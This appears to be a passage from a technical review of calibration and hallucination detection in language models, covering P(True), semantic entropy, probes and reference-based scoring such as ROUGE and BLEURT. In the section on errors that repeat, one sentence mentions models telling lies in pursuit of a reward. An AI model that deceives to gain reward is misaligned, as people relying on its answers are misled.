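Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions, supplied missing words in stories, did arithmetic and school maths problems, and wrote short computer programs. The correctness labels came from automatic checks, such as comparing trivia answers with reference strings, not from human ratings.

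The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size. Showing the model five of its own samples improved the scores on tasks with short answers, but helped less with maths solutions and programs.

Calibration depended heavily on the question format. On multiple-choice questions with visible, lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. When that model had to mark single options as true or false, it was well calibrated except for some overconfidence at the extremes.

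Judging its own answers was harder for the model. Without worked examples from the same task, P(True) was poorly calibrated, and almost all arithmetic answers scored above 0.5, whether right or wrong. With 20 examples, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated, but its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones improved less. The examples came from the same test as the questions, so a user who wants similar calibration needs some marked questions of the same kind.

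Answers from smaller models were also easier for models of every size to judge. One likely reason is that a model tends to rate its own wrong answers as plausible, whereas a smaller model makes mistakes that a larger one can detect.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each training question and used the share of correct ones as the target. After training on trivia only, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.606 on a missing-word task. Training on more tasks, including the missing-word task, raised its AUROC there to 0.853. P(IK) also depended on sources in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article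 with the answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) later found that training on bare "solve" or "delegate" labels left models with only about a third of their original maths performance on average. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct predictions, preserved that performance and usually gave better predictions.

### Errors in judging and errors in writing

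Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, mathematically relate writing statements to judging whether they are valid. They argue that a base model will write errors if its probabilities can't separate valid statements from errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) made an earlier version of this argument.

They divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones, which includes "I don't know", and a set *E* of errors. They then define a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its texts come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors drawn at random, each with the same chance. The model's likelihood supplies the verdict: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv is the share of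 wrong verdicts on the test, then

$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, δ, is a form of calibration error. It compares the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold with their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof adds up the two ways to fail the test:

- **An error passes as valid.** Each such error has a probability above 1/|*E*|. The share of all errors that pass is therefore no larger than the probability that the model writes one of them.
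- **A valid text fails.** If this happens often, much of the training distribution lies below the threshold, and so does about as much of the model's own probability, give or take δ. Valid texts below the threshold can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of it, so the rest belongs to errors.

The factor of 2 appears because errors and valid texts each make up half of the test.

For a person's birthday, for example, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.005. If the model misjudges 20% of the items in the test and δ is zero, it must give a wrong date at least 39% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also show that for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data.

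The result assumes that the training data contain no errors. This is unrealistic, but Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on real data to make more errors. Errors must also far outnumber valid replies, or the second term weakens the bound. Finally, δ must be small. Pretraining encourages this, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training loss by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A model that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but has a large δ.

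The inequality gives only a minimum error rate, so a model that does well on the test may still write many errors. It also applies only to verdicts based on likelihood, so P(True) may separate true answers from false ones better than likelihood does.

### Likelihood, P(True) and a probe on the same questions

Gekhman and colleagues tested this on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and added the reference answer if it was missing. For each question, they paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often the right one scored higher. This is similar to an AUROC calculated separately for each question.

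P(True) beat both likelihood and length-normalised likelihood for all three models on all four kinds of question. A probe did better still. It is a simple classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct from the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the question and answer. On average, the probe scored 40% higher than the best method based on output probabilities. The average gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

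Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the models hold factual knowledge that their outputs don't reveal. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't written a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. However, the researchers trained the probe on 2,000 questions of the same four kinds, each with a right and a wrong answer. P(True) had no such training, which may explain part of the gap between the two methods. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score also raised accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most likely answer.

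Another model labelled each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference. The researchers checked 1,080 of these labels by hand and estimated that 91% to 100% of the answers marked correct were in fact correct, depending on the kind of question. The labelling model's overall accuracy was over 99%, but that figure is less informative because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1.

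### The effect of post-training

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, tends to damage calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They asked each model about all four options of MMLU questions, using P(True) and two forms of stated confidence, in which the model writes a percentage or chooses a phrase such as "very high". The table gives the calibration error, averaged over the six models.

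| Method | Base model | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 |

P(True) was better calibrated than stated confidence on average, but it was still poor after post-training. One option in four is correct, so always answering 25% would give a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. In the chat format, P(True) had a Brier score worse than 0.1875 for five of the six instruction-tuned models.

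The models were also more confident in an answer that appeared as their own. When the researchers moved the same answer from the assistant's message to the user's, P(True) fell by 0.16 on average, and its calibration error fell by 0.10. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with a fall of 0.08. Presenting an answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence, though some remains.

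The likelihood of an answer also becomes less trustworthy after instruction tuning. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. They counted an answer as confident if its average token probability, the inverse of perplexity, was at least 0.95. The instruction-tuned versions gave 10 to 35 times as many confident wrong answers. They also gave many more confident right answers, but the share of confident answers that were wrong still rose, from 3–4% in the base models to 11–26%. The chat format explains some of the rise in confident errors, but the three instruction-tuned models that Huang and colleagues tested without it still made 4 to 14 times as many as their base versions.

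Kalai and colleagues blame part of the problem on how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model always scores higher on average by guessing. They suggest stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, answering raises a model's score on average only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

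Some of the miscalibration is easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed it in an early assistant model by flattening its probabilities, using the same temperature for three different tests. This adjustment moves a normalised P(True) closer to 0.5 but keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't help separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gives them similar scores.

### Stated confidence and changes of prompt

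Whether P(True) ranks answers better than stated confidence depends on the model and the task. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared them on trivia, and *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) compared them on questions about tables. The figures are AUROCs computed against each study's correctness labels.

| Model | Questions | P(True) | Stated confidence |
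|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Trivia | 0.920 | 0.956 |
| Claude Sonnet | Trivia | 0.959 | 0.937 |
| Gemini | Tables | 0.507 | 0.812 |

The trivia results are so close that a few answers could reverse their order, since each model answered 99 questions and DeepSeek got only nine wrong. The difference on tables is much larger, and P(True) was also weak for the other two models in that study, with AUROCs of at most 0.61. Stated confidence can be weak too. In *The First Token Knows* (2026), its AUROC on factual questions averaged 0.70 across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, lower than that of a score based on the probabilities of the answer's first token.

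The choice of prompt can also determine which measure performs better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) calculated the token probability of the same answers in different contexts. Its AUROC was 0.775 after the prompt that had produced the answers, 0.730 after a prompt ending in "Guess:", and 0.573 with little context. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.708, which was below token probability with either of the fuller prompts but well above it with little context. The prompt mattered less in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, which tried two prompts for P(True) on a set of science questions. The calibration error differed by less than 0.02 between them for both models in its results.

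Direct evidence from human labels is less encouraging. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested P(True) on RAGTruth, the human-labelled test of faithfulness mentioned earlier. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.63 for Llama 2 13B and was uninformative for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. For Llama 2 13B, counting the tokens in the response did better, at 0.75. This counts against using P(True) to check summaries, but the models are old and the labels measure faithfulness, not factuality, so it doesn't settle how well P(True) agrees with people about facts.

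### Errors the model has learned as facts

P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, can expose a mistake if the model judges the answer using information it didn't use to produce it. But a model that has learned a false claim as fact is likely to repeat the claim in its answer and then judge it true. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't distinguish between the truth and "what humans say".

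Even a perfectly calibrated P(True) wouldn't separate all the wrong answers from the right ones. Among answers with a P(True) of 0.95, 5% would be wrong, but they would have the same score as the rest, so no cut-off could pick them out.

Showing the model its own sampled answers helps only if the answers differ. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error. In the instruction-tuned models, 68.4% of these errors were stable, meaning the model repeatedly gave the same false name. A list of five identical wrong answers contains no alternative and may make the error look better supported. Finding such an error requires outside evidence, such as a source, a reference answer or a different model that hasn't learned the same mistake.

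## Measuring how far sampled answers agree in meaning

Several answers to the same question can show a model's uncertainty without the model having to judge them. A model that has learned a fact should state it every time, perhaps in different words, whereas its guesses should vary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The paper's measure, semantic entropy, is high when answers differ in meaning and is unaffected by differences in wording.

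### From ten samples to one number

The model first answers the question about ten times. Farquhar and colleagues sampled these answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and excluded very unlikely tokens. They also took one answer at a temperature of 0.1, at which the model nearly always picks the most likely token. The score is meant to predict whether this last answer is correct.

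A second model then groups the ten samples by meaning. It checks whether one answer entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. Two answers share a group only if each entails the other. "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998", but not the reverse, so the two answers go in separate groups. The check includes the question, because "Paris" makes a claim only as an answer to a question such as "What is the capital of France?" A program compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

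The last step estimates the probability *P*(*C*) of each group *C* and computes the entropy over groups:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{C} P(C) \log P(C)$$

In the simplest version, *P*(*C*) is the share of samples in the group. Suppose seven of ten answers name one architect, two name another and one names a third. With natural logarithms, the entropy is −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1), or 0.80 nats.

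| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

Ten sampled answers with the same meaning have a semantic entropy of zero, even if all ten are false. Semantic entropy also differs from the share of samples that give the most common answer. A 5–5 split between two answers has a lower entropy than a 7–2–1 split among three, although its most common answer makes up a smaller share of the samples.

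Semantic entropy measures the spread of answers to a question, so every answer to that question gets the same score. In the 7, 2 and 1 example, the architect named seven times and the architect named once both score 0.80. A question with many right answers, such as a request to name a French river, can also produce high entropy when the model has made no mistake.

### Weighting by likelihood, counting, and SelfCheckGPT

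The main version in Farquhar and colleagues' study weights the samples by likelihood. It adds up the length-normalised probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescales the totals to sum to 1. Suppose the seven agreeing answers have different wordings and a length-normalised probability of 0.6 each, and the other three, in groups of two and one, have 0.3 each. The group totals are 4.2, 0.6 and 0.3, which rescale to 0.82, 0.12 and 0.06. The entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.58 because the model assigned higher probabilities to the majority answers.

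Farquhar and colleagues call the version that only counts samples discrete semantic entropy, and they found that it performed about as well. It works with any service that returns text, including the many reasoning models that don't provide token probabilities. It can also detect uncertainty that hidden reasoning conceals. If a model's reasoning reaches 1912 in some runs and 1915 in others, as in the earlier example, ten samples would probably include both years.

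SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, also needs only text. It checks each sentence of an answer against several other answers to the same prompt. A sentence that the other answers do not support is more likely to be false. Unlike semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT can give different scores to different statements in one answer.

The comparison can be a crude word count. One module of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later system of the same kind, counts how often each word of the answer appears across all the samples, grouping words of very similar meaning. A name or date that rarely appears in the other samples gets a low probability, which makes the answer look suspect. This method takes little computation, but it doesn't show whether two sentences with the same words make the same claim.

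### The 2024 study and its labels

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and arithmetic word problems, using 400 questions from each dataset. Some datasets include passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld these passages because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study. The six models, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, had 7 to 70 billion parameters and answered in single sentences.

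Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set. P(True) scored 0.698, although its prompt included up to 20 marked examples, and a classifier trained on the models' internal activations scored 0.687. Ordinary entropy, which used the same number of samples but did not group them by meaning, scored 0.691. Most of semantic entropy's advantage therefore seems to come from the grouping and not from the extra sampling.

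Those correctness labels came from GPT-4, which compared each answer with a reference answer. Farquhar and colleagues checked several automatic labelling methods against human judgement and chose GPT-4 because it did best. The AUROC of 0.790 still measures agreement with GPT-4's labels, so it reflects agreement with people only indirectly.

A smaller test on biographies used human labels directly. GPT-4 wrote about 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, and the researchers labelled 150 claims from these texts by hand, judging 45 to be false. For each claim, a program generated six questions that the claim would answer, collected three new answers to each, and averaged the entropy over the six questions. The count-only version had a higher AUROC than an adapted P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, but P(True) did slightly better once the program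 had discarded more than 20% of the claims, starting with the most doubtful. With only 150 claims from 21 texts, small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

### Medical questions and smaller gains

The closest comparison with expert judgement comes from medicine. *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 1,670 questions from the UK membership examination in obstetrics and gynaecology. According to a preprint of the study (Jones, 2025), the questions weren't public, so GPT-4o should not have seen them in training. On the full set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. On 105 questions where specialists judged the answers, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97 and perplexity 0.57.

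The result on the specialists' labels is impressive, and even the low end of its 95% interval is 0.91. It is less clear why it is so much higher than the result on the full set. The other labels may contain more errors, or the 105 questions may have been easier to separate. The grouping step succeeded on only 30% of questions, although Penny-Dimri and colleagues found the score informative even when the grouping was incomplete.

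The advantage is less consistent in newer and smaller models. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared the count-only version with length-normalised likelihood on trivia questions, biomedical questions, and medical exam questions rewritten to have open answers. The table gives AUROCs for the trivia and medical exam questions, measured against a judge model's labels.

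| Model | Trivia, semantic entropy | Trivia, likelihood | Medical, semantic entropy | Medical, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.664 | 0.688 | 0.690 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.632 | 0.648 | 0.613 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.504 | 0.701 | 0.635 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.783 | 0.772 | 0.551 |
| Average | 0.826 | 0.646 | 0.702 | 0.622 |

Semantic entropy's lead with Llama was 0.22 on trivia but disappeared on medical questions. It kept some advantage on medical questions with the other three models, and its average lead there was 0.08, compared with 0.18 on trivia and 0.10 on biomedical questions. The tie with Llama is weak evidence because each test set had about 150 questions and Llama answered only 22% of the medical ones correctly. Its AUROC therefore depends on roughly 33 right answers and has a standard error of more than 0.05. There is stronger evidence that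 scores were lower on medical questions across all the models, since even the average for semantic entropy fell by 0.12.

### Deciding when to abstain

Phillips and colleagues argue that a good AUROC does not make a score safe for deciding when a model should decline to answer. A developer might want at most 5% of the answers that users see to be wrong. The usual method is to find a cut-off that achieves this on one set of marked questions and then apply it to new ones. This requires very few errors among the answers that the score rates most confident, and semantic entropy may not meet that requirement.

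Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and 60 of its answers have zero entropy. Of these, 51 are right and 9 are wrong. Of the other 40, 9 are right and 31 are wrong, and entropy ranks these 40 no better than chance. The AUROC is 0.81, which looks respectable. But the strictest cut-off that lets the model answer anything admits all 60 zero-entropy answers, and 15% of them are wrong, so the developer can't meet a 5% limit on the error rate unless the model declines every question.

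Phillips and colleagues found this pattern with Qwen on trivia, where many answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of zero. With Ministral on biomedical questions, the scores based on entropy brought the error rate below 15% only when the model answered very few questions.

They propose adding a probe trained to predict correctness, like the one in the previous section, which can give different scores to two answers that both have zero entropy. On trivia, adding the probe raised the AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910 with Qwen but lowered it from 0.884 to 0.863 with Llama. The probe also needs marked questions for training, about 700 per question set in this study.

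Phillips and colleagues describe the combined score as generally better. Their results support this for likelihood, where adding the probe raised the AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Adding it to semantic entropy raised the AUROC in only five combinations and brought the actual error rate closer to the target in only five. The study therefore provides good evidence that entropy alone is not enough for strict error limits, but weaker evidence that this probe solves the problem.

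### Probes and estimates from fewer samples

Sampling five to ten answers multiplies the computation for each question by five to ten, according to *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024). Grouping the answers by meaning adds more. If ten answers all differ in meaning, the program compares 45 pairs, with up to two entailment checks per pair, one in each direction, for a maximum of 90. Ten answers that agree need only 18 checks, so the questions on which the model is least certain take the most computation.

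Kossen and colleagues train a probe to predict semantic entropy, which avoids sampling several answers to each new question. For each training question, they record the model's activations, sample ten answers and label the entropy as high or low. The probe learns to predict that label from the activations alone. These can come from the end of the question, before the model has written anything, or from the end of a single answer. Training doesn't require knowing which answers are true, so any collection of suitable questions will do.

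These probes worked better on new kinds of question than probes trained directly on correctness, but not as well as the full sampling method. Phillips and colleagues also found, with newer models, that the entropy probe did worse than semantic entropy itself. Its average AUROCs were 0.745 on trivia, 0.723 on biomedical questions and 0.610 on medical ones. A probe trained on correctness did better on trivia (0.801) and medical questions (0.659) and about equally well on biomedical ones, but it was tested on the same kinds of question it was trained on. Because an entropy probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, even a perfect one would give a low entropy score to a false answer that the model repeats every time.

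Estimating entropy by counting how often each meaning appears works badly with few samples. If a model is evenly split between two answers, its true entropy is 0.69, but two samples will agree half the time, and counting then gives zero. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use Bayesian estimation to get more from each sample. They begin with a range of possible distributions over meanings, update it after each sample and report the average entropy across the distributions that remain plausible.

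For instance, suppose there are two possible meanings and every split of probability between them is equally plausible at first. After two samples that agree, the expected entropy is 0.46 instead of 0, and after ten it falls to 0.25.

The method also uses token probabilities. The probability of a meaning must be at least the combined probability of its different wordings sampled so far. If the first answer has a probability of 0.9, its meaning has a probability of at least 0.9, and with two possible meanings the entropy can't exceed 0.33. Even one sample therefore gives some information about the entropy. In practice the number of possible meanings is unknown, so the researchers estimate its distribution from 200 training questions. They can also stop sampling early on easy questions and take more samples for hard ones.

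Ciosek and colleagues report that their method needs 59% of the samples to match the AUROC of the original estimators. The table shows its results on trivia with Llama 3.2 3B.

| Samples | Counting | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.699 | 0.768 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.792 |

Likelihood alone scored 0.614 on the same questions. Simpler scores sometimes beat the Bayesian estimate, however. With a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and two samples, likelihood beat it on the general knowledge set, SQuAD (0.698 against 0.667), and P(True) beat it on Google queries (0.731 against 0.705). With five samples, the Bayesian estimate led on both sets.

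### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. They exclude three other causes of false answers: misconceptions learned from training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the study, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

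Taking more samples doesn't help detect mistakes that a model makes consistently, because all its answers depend on the same training. A larger sample gives a more accurate estimate of how the model divides its probability between meanings, but no new information about which meaning is true. If the model gives a popular misconception 99% of its probability, more samples will only confirm that the entropy is low.

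About two-thirds of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues found in instruction-tuned models were stable. The share is probably lower across all errors, because otherwise semantic entropy could not reach the AUROCs it does.

The 2026 study by Kim and colleagues only partly supports this limit. They asked two models each question in 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings, and separated errors that the model never corrected from those it corrected at least once. They call the uncorrected errors confabulations, though Farquhar and colleagues use that word for answers that vary. Seven detectors based on uncertainty, including SelfCheckGPT but not semantic entropy, missed 34% of the uncorrected errors and 36% of the others.

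The near tie may arise because a model that never gives the right name can still invent a different wrong one each time, which a consistency check can catch. A gap appeared when the researchers added an instruction that allowed the model to reply "I don't know". Most of the uncorrected errors then moved into a separate class for expressed doubt, and the share of all errors that were uncorrected fell from 36% to 4%. The detectors missed 50% of the uncorrected errors that remained, compared with 36% of the errors that some version of the question corrected. The remaining errors are the closest in the study to stable misconceptions, because the model kept giving an answer even when it was allowed to say it didn't know. But the detectors differed greatly, so the average is a poor guide to how any one of them performed.

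The problem may be worse with stronger models. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* that weak models guess at random, while stronger ones make educated guesses and so repeat the same mistake. They offer this hypothesis to explain why combining models helped more when the models were strong, but they did not test it directly.

Their remedy is to pool samples from several models before computing the entropy. If one model gives the same false answer five times and another gives the right answer five times, each model's entropy is zero, but the pooled entropy is 0.69. Till and colleagues tested this on 11 sets of questions about reasoning and knowledge, including TruthfulQA, with 40 samples or slightly fewer per question. Across 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models, the pooled score's AUROC was on average 5.6% higher than the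 median member's and 1.8% higher than the best member's. The gain over the best member is small, perhaps because models trained on much of the same text learn some of the same misconceptions, and pooling can't detect an error that every member repeats.

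## Comparing answers with reference answers

Comparing a model's answer with a reference answer that a person has checked can reveal an error even if every model makes it. For this to work, a program must be able to recognise the same answer in different words. The oldest measures count shared words, and later ones use a language model to estimate how similar the two texts are. Faithfulness measures compare the model's answer with a source document instead.

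### BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and BLEURT

BLEU counts how many word sequences in an answer, usually one to four words long, also appear in the reference, and lowers the score of answers that are too short. It works well for translation but often misses valid paraphrases, as *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) notes. It also works poorly with short references. "George Eliot" has no three-word sequence, so the standard formula gives even a perfect answer zero unless the software adjusts for this.

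ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them. If that series has *L* words, the answer *n* and the reference *m*, then

$$P = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2L}{n + m}$$

Precision, *P*, is the share of the answer that matches the reference, and recall, *R*, is the share of the reference that the answer covers. Suppose the question is who wrote *Middlemarch* and the only reference answer is "George Eliot", the pen name of Mary Ann Evans.

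| Answer | Correct? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The novel Middlemarch was written by George Eliot | Yes | 2/8 | 2/2 | 0.4 |
| George Orwell | No | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Mary Ann Evans | Yes | 0/3 | 0/2 | 0 |

The wrong answer has the highest score, so any cut-off that accepts the correct sentence also accepts "George Orwell". Recall alone would rank those two answers correctly, but it would also give a perfect score to "George Orwell, not George Eliot". Some studies of uncertainty use ROUGE to label answers as correct or incorrect, so these scoring mistakes can lead to wrong labels.

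BERTScore compares an answer with the reference by meaning instead of spelling. It uses BERT, an early language model, to turn each token into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. It then matches each token with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. This helps with paraphrases, but an answer that names the wrong novelist may also score well, because two novelists' surnames may have similar lists of numbers.

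*BLEURT* (2020) introduced a measure that learns from human ratings. According to *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022), BLEURT's developers first altered Wikipedia sentences, for example by dropping words or translating them into another language and back. They trained BERT to predict how BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore would rate each altered sentence against the original, then trained it further on data for the specific task. They tested BLEURT on translation and on descriptions of structured data, where a wrong name is only one of many possible faults.

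### Closest true answer minus closest false answer

TruthfulQA's false reference answers allow a better comparison. Lin and colleagues find the true reference most similar to the model's answer *a* and the false reference most similar to it, and subtract:

$$\text{score}(a) = \max_{t \in T} \text{sim}(a, t) - \max_{f \in F} \text{sim}(a, f)$$

An answer counts as true if its similarity to the true reference answers, minus its similarity to the false ones, is above zero. Words from the question tend to raise both similarities, so much of their effect cancels out.

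One question in the test asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and a true reference is "Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot." Suppose the only false reference is "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you will develop arthritis." GPT-3 repeated the words of the question and then said "you may develop arthritis". ROUGE1, which counts shared single words, gives this reply an F1 of 0.64 with the true reference and 0.91 with the false one. The false reference scores higher, so the measure correctly marks the reply false. But the correct reply "You will not develop arthritis" scores 0.13 with the true reference and 0.50 with the false one, so the measure marks it false too. This happens because denying a misconception takes nearly the same words as stating it.

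Lin and colleagues tried three versions of the similarity function: ROUGE1, BLEURT and GPT-3-Sim, a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that they trained to predict whether two answers mean the same thing. The table gives the share of answers on which each version matched the human label. The first column of figures gives the share that would have matched if every answer had been labelled false.

| Source of the answers | All false | ROUGE1 | BLEURT | GPT-3-Sim |
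|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3, standard prompt | 79.6% | 89.0% | 90.8% | 90.9% |
| Largest GPT-3, "helpful" prompt | 41.9% | 91.9% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Largest GPT-3, "harmful" prompt | 87.5% | 84.8% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| Largest GPT-3, long answers | 64.3% | 66.6% | 67.6% | 70.7% |
| UnifiedQA, four sizes | 42–50% | 55–68% | 58–71% | 57–67% |
| Human participant | 6.0% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 81.0% |

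BLEURT did best on the "helpful" prompt, at 94%, probably in part because that prompt produces many replies of "I have no comment", which are easy to match. It did much worse on the answers a person wrote and on those from UnifiedQA, a family of question-answering models whose answers differ greatly in form from GPT-3's. A judge trained on human labels did better than all three versions on every set of answers.

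The results for the "harmful" prompt, which encourages false answers, show why such comparisons need a baseline. BLEURT was right 82% of the time, but labelling every answer false would have been right 87.5% of the time. For the human participant, labelling every answer true would have matched 94% of the labels. BLEURT may still contain some information about truth where it is less accurate than a baseline, but its accuracy doesn't demonstrate that.

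BLEURT can also distort a comparison between a person and a model. It disagreed with about 28% of the labels on the human participant's answers. Only 6% of those answers were false, so BLEURT must have marked at least 22% of the answers false when they were true. It would therefore have rated the participant truthful on at most 78% of questions instead of 94%.

### Missing references and short answers

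Tests of factual knowledge often use a stricter rule called exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, ignoring capitalisation, punctuation and articles. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) checked how many correct answers this rule rejects in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. Two of them used a search engine to judge 12 systems' answers to 301 real Google queries, and a third person settled disagreements. Without worked examples in its prompt, InstructGPT had an accuracy of 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. With 64 worked examples, it ranked first by human judgement (75.8%) but next to last by exact match (33.9%).

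Exact match rejected 493 correct answers, half of which meant the same as a reference answer. Another 21% answered questions with several possible answers, and 15% were more or less specific than the reference. About 14% involved ambiguous questions or wrong references, such as one that named the K'iche' as Mexico's largest ethnic group. A better similarity function can match paraphrases, but it can't add a missing reference answer or correct a wrong one.

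*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) measured both kinds of failure with human labels that didn't depend on the references. Raters looked up the facts themselves for 400 answers to trivia questions and Google queries. The table shows how much credit, on a scale from 0 to 1, each grader wrongly withheld from correct answers and wrongly gave to incorrect ones. It also shows each grader's AUROC against the human labels.

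| Grader | Credit withheld from correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.584 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.806 |
| Reference appears in the answer | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.829 |
| BEM, a model trained to recognise equivalent answers | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.854 |
| Yes-or-no judge that sees the references | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.894 |
| FactForm, a judge with references and retrieved facts | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.985 |

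The answers came from an older collection, EVOUNA, whose labels followed the references. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers it marked incorrect were factually correct, but only about 4% of those it marked correct were wrong. So a match with the reference is good evidence that an answer is right, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that it is wrong. Their method, FactForm, accepts any answer that matches the reference and consults facts from Wikipedia only for the rest. It was less accurate than the yes-or-no judge on answers that EVOUNA had marked correct, and they concede that complete and current references are "hard to beat".

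Comparison with references is adequate for short answers with one accepted form, or a few forms that the test lists. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), the original EVOUNA study, found that word matching on trivia questions ranked five systems in the same order as people did and put each within five points of its human score. On Google queries, word matching changed the order and put one system almost 20 points below its human score. In *FAIRP* (2026), a study of systems that retrieve images, rule-based matching agreed with people on 93.7% of 300 answers (a kappa of 0.836), slightly more often than a judge model did. The raters could see the references, so this agreement shows that the rules applied them much as people would, but it does not show that the references were correct.

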